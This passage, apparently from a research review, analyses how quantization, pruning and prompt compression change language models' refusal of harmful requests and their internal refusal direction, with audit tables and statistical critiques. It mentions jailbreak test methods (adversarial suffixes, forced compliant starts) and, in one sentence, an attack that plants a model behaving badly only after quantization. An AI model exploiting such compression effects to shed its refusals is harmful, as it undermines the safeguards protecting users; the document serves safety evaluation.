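| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

With this many questions, differences of less than about two points for Llama or three for Mistral could be due to chance. Four of the six 4-bit copies lost more than that. QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so results from one model would have been a poor predictor of results from the other. The number of bits didn't reliably predict the result either, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM copy did about as well as its 4-bit AWQ copy. Kaya describes a larger version of this audit, with 66 quantized variants, and again no method was consistently the safest.

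Prasad and Pal (2026) reported more reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at full precision, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy complied with harmful requests no more often than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals to begin with; its harmful compliance rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent.

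The two audits' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Prasad and Pal used AWQ for all their 4-bit copies, and AWQ did only moderate damage in Kharinaev and colleagues' test too. The largest losses at 4 bits came from QUIP# and QUIK, which Prasad and Pal didn't test.

Prasad and Pal consider sampling a larger risk than quantization. At temperature 1, their measure of how often a model's decision flips reached 53 per cent in vulnerable models, even where average compliance changed little. Quantizing a model and raising its temperature together generally did about as much harm as expected from their separate effects, or less.

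Model size seems to matter at 2 bits. Park and colleagues (2026) started a compliant answer in the assistant's part of the chat format and had GGUF copies continue it. According to Kaya, the failures at 2 bits were mostly in the smallest models. Other recent audits add to the disagreement. Kadadekar found that some formats changed refusal by tens of points, and Kaya found 4-bit effects in opposite directions in two small models.

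### Why the effect can go either way

Margins can explain much of this disagreement. A request's margin is the log-odds that the model refuses it, so the model refuses when the margin is positive and answers when it is negative. The table shows five requests and three ways quantization could change their margins.

| Request | Original | Halved | Lowered by 0.4 | Random errors of ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
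| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Refusals | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the margins doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but it makes those decisions easier to change later. Lowering all the margins makes the model answer one more request, and raising them all by 0.4 would make it refuse one more. The random errors make the model answer one request it had refused and refuse one it had answered, so the refusal rate stays the same.

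Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which of these patterns occurs in 16 language models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports their result, the margin after quantization is roughly

m′ ≈ c·m + b

with *c* usually below 1, and this line predicts how many decisions flip. Shrinking alone cannot flip a decision, so the flips must come from the offset *b* or from errors around the line. Kaya adds that Wu and colleagues found different effects on different kinds of decision. If the offset differs for refusals and for, say, multiple-choice answers, a copy can lose refusals without losing accuracy.

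The pattern also varies between models. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that makes decisions in a single pass without writing text and found almost no shrinkage. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, but the offset moved from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits and the errors grew.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes quantization as random noise instead. It examines reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that a decision with margin *m* flips is

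P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16 per cent for a margin of one σ and about 2 per cent for two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9 per cent of flips had margins below two σ. The formula did much worse for some judge models. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B it predicted 23.6 per cent flips, and the actual figure was 37.6. Anyone who quantizes the judge to save memory may therefore change the labels as well.

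Random noise can change the overall refusal rate if the original model's weak refusals and weak answers on the test set differ in number. Suppose a model weakly refuses 60 requests in a test set of 1,000 and weakly answers 20, and noise flips a quarter of each group. The copy then answers 15 requests that the original refused and refuses five that it answered, so harmful compliance rises by one percentage point. On a set of 1,000 jailbreaks where the original weakly refuses 20 and weakly answers 60, the same noise lowers harmful compliance by one point. A model that refuses firmly has few requests in either group, which may be why the increase in Prasad and Pal's test was largest in the model with the weakest refusals.

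The number format matters too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers a related form of compression, which rounds the attention data a model stores while processing text but leaves the weights unchanged. It tested 11 models on 1,894 prompts and found no precision that was safe for all of them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one standard 8-bit format produced a flip rate of 30.3 per cent, roughly 150 times that of a simulated 8-bit format with evenly spaced values. An 8-bit null is therefore useful only once someone has checked that its particular format is harmless. An attacker can also exploit rounding by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

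Finally, whether the copy appears to comply more or less often than the original can depend on how a judge labels the responses. Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and fully answers 20, while the copy refuses 75, partly answers 10 and fully answers 15. The measured compliance rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent if the judge counts partial answers as compliance, but falls to 15 per cent if it counts them as refusals.

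## Cases where the direction moved and refusal weakened: pruning and compressed prompts

Audits of quantized copies disagree on whether refusal weakens, but heavy pruning has a more consistent effect. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing whole layers from small language models lowered refusal of unsafe requests in all four model families, from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights from six models that process both images and text, and harmful compliance rose in all six, by 2.8 to 15.4 percentage points. Heavily pruned copies should therefore be where a change in the refusal direction is most likely to reveal a loss of safety.

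*Decoding Compressed Trust*, a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, compared five compression techniques on three language models and found that quantized copies were more trustworthy than pruned ones. The most direct attempt to explain this difference focuses on the refusal direction.

### The direction in nine compressed copies

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used two pruning methods, each removing half the weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so it keeps a small weight if its input is large enough. They also made quantized copies with AWQ and LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method.

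Wanda needs sample text to measure the inputs, and Chhabra and Khalili tried two sets. One was Alpaca without its safety-related examples. The other paired harmful requests from AdvBench with Llama 2's refusals, which makes Wanda more likely to keep the weights that matter when the model refuses.

They then repeated the full extraction procedure on each copy and found, in every case, a single vector that stopped refusal when ablated and caused it when added. Pruning had therefore not destroyed the mechanism, but the selected vector was often quite different from the original.

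| Model | Layer | Token, counted from the template's end | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 14 | last | |
| Wanda, refusals | 12 | 5th from last | 0.351 |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 14 | 5th from last | 0.539 |
| Magnitude | 12 | 5th from last | 0.337 |
| LLM.int8() | 14 | last | 0.996 |
| AWQ | 14 | last | 0.996 |
| Llama 3, original | 12 | 5th from last | |
| Wanda, refusals | 13 | 5th from last | 0.732 |
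| Wanda, Alpaca | 12 | 5th from last | 0.902 |
| LLM.int8() | 12 | 5th from last | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 12 | 5th from last | 0.994 |

The researchers left out a magnitude-pruned Llama 3 because it had lost too much general ability. They concluded from the other copies that pruning reduces safety because it changes the refusal direction, and that quantized copies are safer because they keep that direction.

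However, the pruning may have been more severe than the quantization. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50 per cent for every method, which would mean 8 bits per weight for a 16-bit model. If they also ran AWQ at 8 bits, instead of the usual 4, they compared mild quantization with severe pruning.

### Comparing the cosine with harmful compliance

The safety test used 100 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as compliance if it contained no refusal phrase. Chhabra and Khalili posed the requests in three ways: plainly, with adversarial suffixes (strings that make a model more likely to comply), and with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal. The plain test left out the chat template, and the sampling test ran both with and without it. The table gives harmful compliance as a percentage.

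| Model | Cosine | Plain, no template | With suffix | Sampling, no template | Sampling, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | | 16 | 9 | 27.0 | 0.6 |
| Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | 17 | 13 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 0.539 | 17 | 24 | 31.6 | 2.2 |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 60 | 35 | 49.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3, original | | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | 1 | 4 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
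| Wanda, Alpaca | 0.902 | 4 | 13 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

The test covered only copies whose direction had changed, so it can't show that copies with an unchanged direction still refuse. The claim about quantized copies is based on earlier studies of other models. Some quantized copies refuse less often even though their direction is unchanged.

Magnitude pruning fits the explanation best, since it produced the lowest cosine and by far the largest rise in compliance among the pruned copies. But the Llama 2 copy pruned with Wanda using refusals had almost the same cosine, and it answered only one more plain request than the original. When suffixes were added to the requests, its compliance rose from 9 to 13 per cent, which could easily be chance with 100 requests.

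The Wanda copies contradict the explanation more directly. In both models, the copy with the higher cosine lost more refusals. Llama 3 pruned with Alpaca had a cosine of 0.902 and kept the original layer and token, yet its compliance with suffixes rose by 12 points. Compliance rose by only three points in the copy with a cosine of 0.732. Across all five pruned copies, the correlation between the cosine and this rise is about −0.33, which has the expected sign but is no evidence of a relationship with so few copies.

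The sample text probably explains the reversal. Pruning with refusals to AdvBench requests protects the weights that produce such refusals, and the safety test used other AdvBench requests. This seems to have preserved refusal but not the selected direction.

The missing template also makes magnitude pruning a weaker example of the direction moving and refusal weakening together. Chhabra and Khalili measured the direction at template tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without those tokens. With the template, the magnitude-pruned copy complied in only 1.0 per cent of the sampling tests, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original. The copy therefore still refused almost everything in the format used to measure its direction, even though that direction had a cosine of only 0.34 with the original's. Its refusal weakened without the template and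 under adversarial suffixes.

### Vectors from different layers and tokens

The low cosine similarities in Llama 2 may not mean that pruning rotated the refusal direction. The selection step picked a vector from the template's last token in the original model, but from the fifth token from the end in all three pruned copies, and from a different layer as well in two of them. Vectors taken from those different places could differ just as much within the unmodified model, and Chhabra and Khalili don't report that comparison.

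A small change in the selection scores can cause such a switch. Suppose the original model has two good candidates, vector A at the last token with a bypass score of −5.0 and vector B at the fifth from last with a score of −4.9, and the cosine between them is 0.35. The procedure selects A because its score is lower. If pruning leaves both vectors unchanged but raises A's score to −4.8, the procedure selects B, and the reported cosine drops from 1 to 0.35.

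Sampling noise is a less likely explanation. *AnchorRep* (2026) repeated the extraction on Llama-3-8B with new random seeds, and the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.995 with one another and 0.98 to 0.99 with the standard version. Its method differs from the usual one in using only 15 harmful prompts and ten refusal templates, but changing the number of either, or the wording of the templates, never lowered the cosine with the standard version below 0.94.

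Among the pruned copies, only Llama 3 pruned with Alpaca can be compared cleanly with its original, because both vectors come from the same layer and token. The cosine between them is 0.902, which suggests that the direction turned modestly. For the other pruned Llama 3 copy, the layer changed from 12 to 13, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the token also changed.

### Repairing the pruned copies

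Chhabra and Khalili also used the original direction to restore refusal. Their method, AIRD (Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction), edits the layer that the direction came from, without further training. It changes the attention and MLP weights so that their output along the original direction becomes somewhat larger. The table gives the relative change in harmful compliance, in per cent.

| Pruned copy | Plain, no template | With suffix | Sampling, no template | Sampling, with template |
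|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda, refusals | −41 | −15 | −14 | 0 |
| Llama 2, Wanda, Alpaca | −17 | −41 | −12.5 | −10 |
| Llama 2, magnitude | −20 | −14.2 | +2.4 | −40 |
| Llama 3, Wanda, refusals | −18.4 | 0 | 0 | −22.3 |
| Llama 3, Wanda, Alpaca | −33.3 | −16.6 | −17.9 | −10.7 |

These percentages make the effects look larger than they are. The 41 per cent reduction in the first row is a drop from 17 answered requests to about 10, compared with 16 for the original model. The magnitude-pruned copy still answered 48 of 100 plain requests after the repair, three times as many as the original. Some of the Llama 3 figures don't fit the test as described, because a copy that answers one request in 100 cannot improve by 18.4 per cent.

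Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by no more than two points. Chhabra and Khalili don't report whether the repaired copies refuse more harmless requests, which is an obvious risk of amplifying refusal.

The repair also casts doubt on their diagnosis. If the pruned copies had stopped using the original direction, amplifying it should have done little, but compliance usually fell. Later layers therefore probably still respond to that direction, even where the selection step now picks another. This agrees with the evidence that several directions can control refusal in the same model. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would be a useful control, since any small change to the weights can flip borderline answers.

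### What a decisive comparison would need

To test whether rotating the refusal direction causes the loss of refusals, researchers would need many copies compressed by different amounts, for example pruned at every level from 10 to 50 per cent and quantized at every level from 8 bits down to 2. They would compute the difference in means at the original layer and token in each copy, so that a change of layer or token doesn't affect the cosine. They would repeat the extraction within each copy to measure how much of the difference is noise. They would also compute the cosine between the original model's vectors at different layers and tokens to measure how much switching layer or token contributes.

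Every copy would also need a refusal test, including those whose direction hasn't changed. The test should use the chat template and include harmless requests. Severe pruning can damage a model generally, which can both change the direction and weaken refusal without one causing the other. The test should therefore compare copies that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks. If copies with a lower cosine similarity to the original direction still refuse less, the direction provides information that the benchmarks don't.

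Ablating the original direction in the pruned copies would test the causal claim. If this still stops their refusals, the copies depend on that direction as the original model does. If it has no effect but ablating the new vector stops the refusals, the mechanism has moved.

### Mild compression can strengthen refusal

Even a well-measured cosine doesn't show whether a copy refuses more or less, and mild compression can apparently make a model refuse more.

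Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models with Wanda. They inserted 225 harmful tasks into each of ten jailbreak prompts and counted refusals. For Llama 2, pruning up to 20 per cent of the attention-layer weights increased refusals, by 8.5 per cent on average across five categories of harm. At 30 per cent, the model refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna also improved with light pruning, but Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by the text around a harmful task.

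The benefit of pruning depends on the requests. With AdvBench requests in the same jailbreak prompts, the unpruned Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the best pruned copy refused 5,706.

*Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports a similar pattern for a wider range of methods. Pruning of 10 to 30 per cent and quantization down to 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them more vulnerable. The paper also examines the refusal direction, but its abstract describes the results only as "clues" about why some methods do better than others.

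A cosine below 1 is thus compatible with either outcome, and its value is a poor guide to how much compliance changes. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used two different methods to train Gemma-2-9B to refuse, and the resulting directions had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.8 in the late layers. One version complied with 31 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts and the other with none. The direction in Llama 3 pruned with refusals had a similar cosine with the original model's, 0.732, but compliance rose by at most three points.

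### Pruned vision-language models

Pruning can also reduce refusals without increasing harmful answers. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, on 420 inputs with harmful content in the text or the image (*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*). A judge model sorted the answers into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text.

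| Version | Refusals (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Incoherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| Wanda, 30% pruned | 31.7 | 64.4 | 3.8 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 22.0 | 56.1 | 22.0 |
| 4-bit | 33.9 | 64.2 | 1.9 |

The copy with half its weights removed refused only slightly more than half as often as the original, yet it would look safer if judged only by its harmful answers. A phrase matcher would err in the other direction by counting the incoherent answers as compliance. That may have inflated the 60 per cent figure for the magnitude-pruned Llama 2, which also scored lowest of the pruned copies on general benchmarks.

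Elluru and colleagues studied how compression changes visual features, not the refusal direction, in two other vision-language models. They used crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Features shared by the original and pruned versions had an average cosine of 0.10 in BLIP-VQA and 0.47 in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the 4-bit versions. Pruning therefore changed the direction of visual features more than quantization did, much as Chhabra and Khalili found for refusal vectors. However, the pruned copies shared 98 and 92 per cent of their features with the originals, while the 4-bit copies shared only 64 and 76 per cent, so the average cosine of shared features can be high even when many other features have been lost.

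It is less clear whether pruning weakens refusal by damaging a few crucial parts. In LLaVA-v1.6-13B, Elluru and colleagues pruned the 30 components that had the most influence on refusal in a patching experiment. The model then refused 32.5 per cent of inputs, almost the same as the 32.6 per cent after pruning random sets of components. Li, Yi and colleagues had more success with the reverse test, restoring fewer than two in every 10,000 of the pruned weights, all in the attention heads most important for safety. This recovered between 15 and 37 per cent of the lost safety in five models and all of it in the sixth, which had lost only about three points.

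### Compressing the request instead of the model

Pruning changes the later layers as well as the activations they read, so a lower projection may not have its usual effect. Compressing the request avoids this problem because the chat model stays the same. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, used encoders that turn a prompt into a short series of vectors, which the chat model reads in place of the original tokens. They compressed the entire request, whereas developers normally use such encoders for long documents and leave the user's question as text.

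They tested two types of encoder. ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC produces a number that varies with the length of the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused before and after compression.

| Model and encoder | New test set | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
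| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |

For the two models with ICAE, Nguyen and Lin fitted a probe in each layer on uncompressed requests to predict from the prompt's last token whether the model would refuse. They then applied the probes unchanged to compressed requests. Harmful requests that the model normally refuses had clearly positive projections before compression. After compression, their average projection was negative, close to the values for requests the model answers.

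Mistral is the best example of the projection and refusal collapsing together. In Llama 2, the projection also became negative, but the model still refused 77 to 91 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the test set. Anyone relying on the projection would have expected far more harmful answers.

The average may hide many requests whose projection stayed high. Another possible reason is that compression shifted the activations of harmful and harmless requests alike. Comparing compressed harmful requests with compressed harmless ones would reveal such a shift.

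Nguyen and Lin also restored refusal without changing the chat model. They compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a note that it violated safety guidelines, and averaged the differences between the two results. They then added this average to each vector of a compressed request, in proportion to how harmful a small classifier rated that vector. At the highest strength they tested, Mistral's refusals on HarmBench rose from 16.5 to 57.5 per cent, the same rate as for uncompressed requests, and Llama 2's rose from 77.0 to 97.5 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero. Without the classifier, the models, especially Llama 2, refused many harmless requests too. The classifier's only input is the compressed vectors, so these must still contain information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the chat model no longer refuses.

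## Quantized models: changes in refusal that the direction does not predict

Quantization barely moves the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili found cosines of 0.99 and above between the original and quantized directions and took them as a sign that quantized copies stay safe, but they did not test whether those copies still refuse. Kadadekar and Kaya each measured both the direction and the answers. Both found copies that refuse clearly more or less often than the original, with little or no sign of this change in the direction.

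### Ten copies with good quality scores and fewer refusals

Kadadekar tested whether checking a compressed model's quality is enough to show that its safety has survived too. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to about 2.5, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits. Six of the 51 are reference versions, and the study compares the other 45 with them.

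Each version answered 735 ordinary prompts, such as requests for summaries and code. Quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. A keyword search counted refusals in the answers to 220 harmful requests, some plain and some in jailbreak form. Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if its BERTScore falls by at most 2 points while its refusals fall by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its BERTScore fell by slightly more than 2 points.

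The table lists all ten, with changes in percentage points. For eight of them, the last column gives the change in refusals as measured by a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. These figures come from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which documents the same refusal tests.

| Copy | BERTScore | Refusals, keywords | Refusals, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
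| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures within each model. Each of the 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so no rule such as "higher quality means more refusals" holds for every model.

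### How much refusal the copies really lost

The judge's labels also show large losses in the AWQ and GPTQ copies for which the table has both figures, though some are much smaller than the keyword counts suggest. None of the three GGUF copies lost 10 points by the judge's labels. The two methods disagree most on a GGUF copy outside the ten, Llama-3.2-1B in the Q2_K format (about 2.5 bits), which lost 56.8 points by keywords and 2.3 by the judge's labels. It may have refused in unusual words, or the judge may have mistaken garbled text for refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) reports that the two methods differ by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations.

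Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9 per cent of them (kappa 0.87), and none of the ten copies changed category. No person labelled any answers. The agreement shows that the two language models apply the labels in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence for the ten cases, because the refusal losses that define them come from the keyword count.

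A change of software also weakens the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons. According to Banterhearts, the GGUF versions, including the reference versions, ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in the Transformers library. The prompts were the same, but the 51 combinations include no unquantized model in Transformers. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in all 11 copies that ran there. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ copy also gained 27.3 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. Rounding the weights is unlikely to improve ordinary answers that much, so part of the change may come from how the two programs format a prompt or end an answer.

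Prasad and Pal found that AWQ did little harm in most models, which supports the same conclusion. The losses in Kadadekar's study are probably partly real, but their size is uncertain.

### The refusal direction in 11 copies

Kadadekar then looked for an internal measurement that could have identified the dangerous copies, as described in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026). The tests covered the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies and their six originals. For each version, the software computed the difference in means between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at one layer, about 65 per cent of the way through the model. The table compares each copy's direction with the original's and shows the keyword-based change in refusals.

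| Copy | Cosine with original | Length relative to original | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 0.985 | 1.006 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 0.980 | 0.985 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 0.991 | 0.994 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.982 | 0.994 | −20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | 0.991 | 0.995 | −24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | 0.988 | 0.986 | −47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 0.993 | 0.985 | −14 |
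| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 0.985 | 0.982 | −19 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 0.995 | 0.977 | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 0.999 | 1.002 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 0.998 | 1.006 | −12.3 |

The refusal direction in every quantized copy has a cosine above 0.97 with the direction in the original model, and none became more than 2.3 per cent shorter. A cosine threshold could not have sorted these copies by how much refusal they lost. Phi-2 has one of the highest cosines and lost 55.5 points, while the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B has one of the lowest and lost 20.9. In all five models with both GPTQ and AWQ copies, the GPTQ copy had the lower cosine, but it lost more refusals in only three.

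Kadadekar concludes that the cosine has no detectable association with danger and reports a correlation of −0.144 (p = 0.673). The paper gives the sample size as 17, but the p-value matches a sample of 11 copies. The original models cannot be included, since each would only be compared with itself. With 11 copies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and a study of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.76. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.50, so the result does not rule out a strong relationship.

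The correlation also relates the cosine to a score for changes in the wording of refusals, not to the number of refusals lost, so it does not test whether the cosine predicts that loss. Correlating the cosines in the table with the changes in refusals gives about 0.49, with lower-cosine copies tending to lose more refusals. This correlation is not significant either (p is about 0.13), and the copies are not independent because most models appear twice. But it gives little reason to think that the cosine and the loss of refusals are unrelated.

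A second test compared the cosines of the seven hidden-danger copies with those of the other four and found no difference (p = 0.606). The other four are all Qwen2.5 copies whose refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points, but they fall outside the hidden-danger category because their quality dropped too. Since both groups had lost refusals, the test could not show whether the direction distinguishes safe copies from unsafe ones.

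Only the length of the direction separated the two groups (p = 0.036). It ranges from 4.7 in the original Llama-3.2-1B to 72.3 in Phi-2, and Banterhearts suggests that models with a short direction have a weak refusal signal that rounding can easily overwhelm. Phi-2 doesn't fit this explanation, since it has the longest direction and lost most of its refusals. The length also depends on how large a model's activations are. All four copies in the comparison group come from the Qwen family, so the result may just reflect the scale of Qwen's activations.

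### Confidence and error in individual dimensions

Two of the other internal tests measured the probabilities of the first token. Quantization might make a model less sure of its opening words, and so less likely to refuse. AWQ raised this uncertainty in four of five copies, but GPTQ lowered it in five of six. In Llama-3.2-1B the two formats had opposite effects on uncertainty, yet refusal fell by more than 60 points in both copies. The GPTQ copy was the worst in the study, but a check for falling confidence would not have flagged it, because the average probability of its most likely first token rose from 0.29 to 0.37.

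The starting value of 0.29 is odd. The original model refused about 94 per cent of harmful requests, and models that refuse this reliably usually begin with one of a few fixed phrases, so the first token should be highly predictable. The internal tests may therefore have run without the chat template. If so, they measured the activation at the end of the request, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, reflects harmfulness more than the decision to refuse.

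The fourth test measured how much quantization changed what Kadadekar calls safety-associated neurons, the 5 per cent of dimensions in a layer whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model. They changed 1.39 times as much as the other dimensions on average across the 11 copies, with ratios from 1.19 to 1.55. But the ratio was just as large in the copies outside the hidden-danger group (p = 0.979). Activation size is also a simpler possible explanation than special damage to safety. Dimensions that differ greatly between two kinds of prompt tend to have large activations, and large activations tend to have large errors. Comparing these dimensions with equally active ones unrelated to harm would test this explanation.

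### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar had more success with the text of the refusals. Copies that refuse less often also refuse differently: their refusals open in more varied ways and run longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this into a score from four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening
- the share of openings that are distinct
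- the entropy of the openings, which is high when they are spread evenly over many phrases
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature *i*, Δfᵢ is the change from the reference version. Its absolute value is rescaled so that the smallest change among all the copies becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, which gives φᵢ. The index is a weighted sum:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

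A feature's weight is proportional to the strength of its correlation with refusal loss. The share of distinct openings has the strongest correlation, at −0.78. In Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. These changes give a score of 0.43, which counts as high risk.

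With a cutoff of 0.10, the index placed 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group and flagged all ten dangerous ones for direct testing. But Kadadekar derived the weights and the cutoff from the same 45 copies. Recomputing the weights without the copy under test gave the same result, though the features and the cutoff stayed fixed. Detecting all ten dangerous copies only supports a detection rate of at least 72 per cent at the usual confidence level. Each score also depends on which other copies are in the comparison, because after rescaling, a single extreme copy lowers the scores of the rest. Banterhearts gives the same GPTQ copy a score of 0.71.

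It is unclear what the index adds to counting refusals. Computing it requires generating answers to harmful requests and identifying the refusals, which already gives the refusal rate. A drop of at least 10 points in that rate is part of the definition of a dangerous copy, so a 10-point threshold on the same count would identify all ten dangerous copies, although Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate identified only eight. The index might help if wording changes before the refusal rate does, but testing this would require data from copies at several stages of damage.

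### Two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions

Kaya measured smaller changes with tighter controls, comparing 16-bit and quantized versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on identical requests and using one program for nearly all the copies. In the forced start, the software supplies the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues it. In the free start, the model writes its own answer to jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance for the default 4-bit copies, as scored by a judge model.

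| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point changes were significant in the planned tests. The 8-bit copies served as a null comparison, and their rates hardly changed in the forced start. In the free start, Llama's 8-bit copy changed by −1.3 points, which is consistent with no change.

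Qwen's shift also appears with other labels. It is 11.0 points with Llama Guard's labels and 19.4 with Kaya's own, though the interval for the latter is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4. Llama's shift was −14.5 points on the first 200 prompts, and Kaya then confirmed it on 400 new ones. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first set but by only 3.8 on the new prompts, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who used only the first 200 prompts would therefore have reported a third effect that may not exist.

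Llama's 4-bit copy refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 percentage points more often than the original did, while its refusals of ordinary safe requests stayed the same. The copy seems to have become more likely to refuse jailbreak-like phrasing whatever the request is, so it is not safer in any useful sense.

### Mirroring, shuffling and scaling the rounding error

Any error as large as the rounding error might make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant. Alternatively, the effect might depend on which weights go up and which go down. To distinguish these possibilities, Kaya built models with artificial errors the same size as the real one.

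For example, the six original weights from the background section give an output of 0.00 when the third and fourth inputs are −1 and the others are 1.

| Original | Rounded | Mirrored | Shuffled | Half error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
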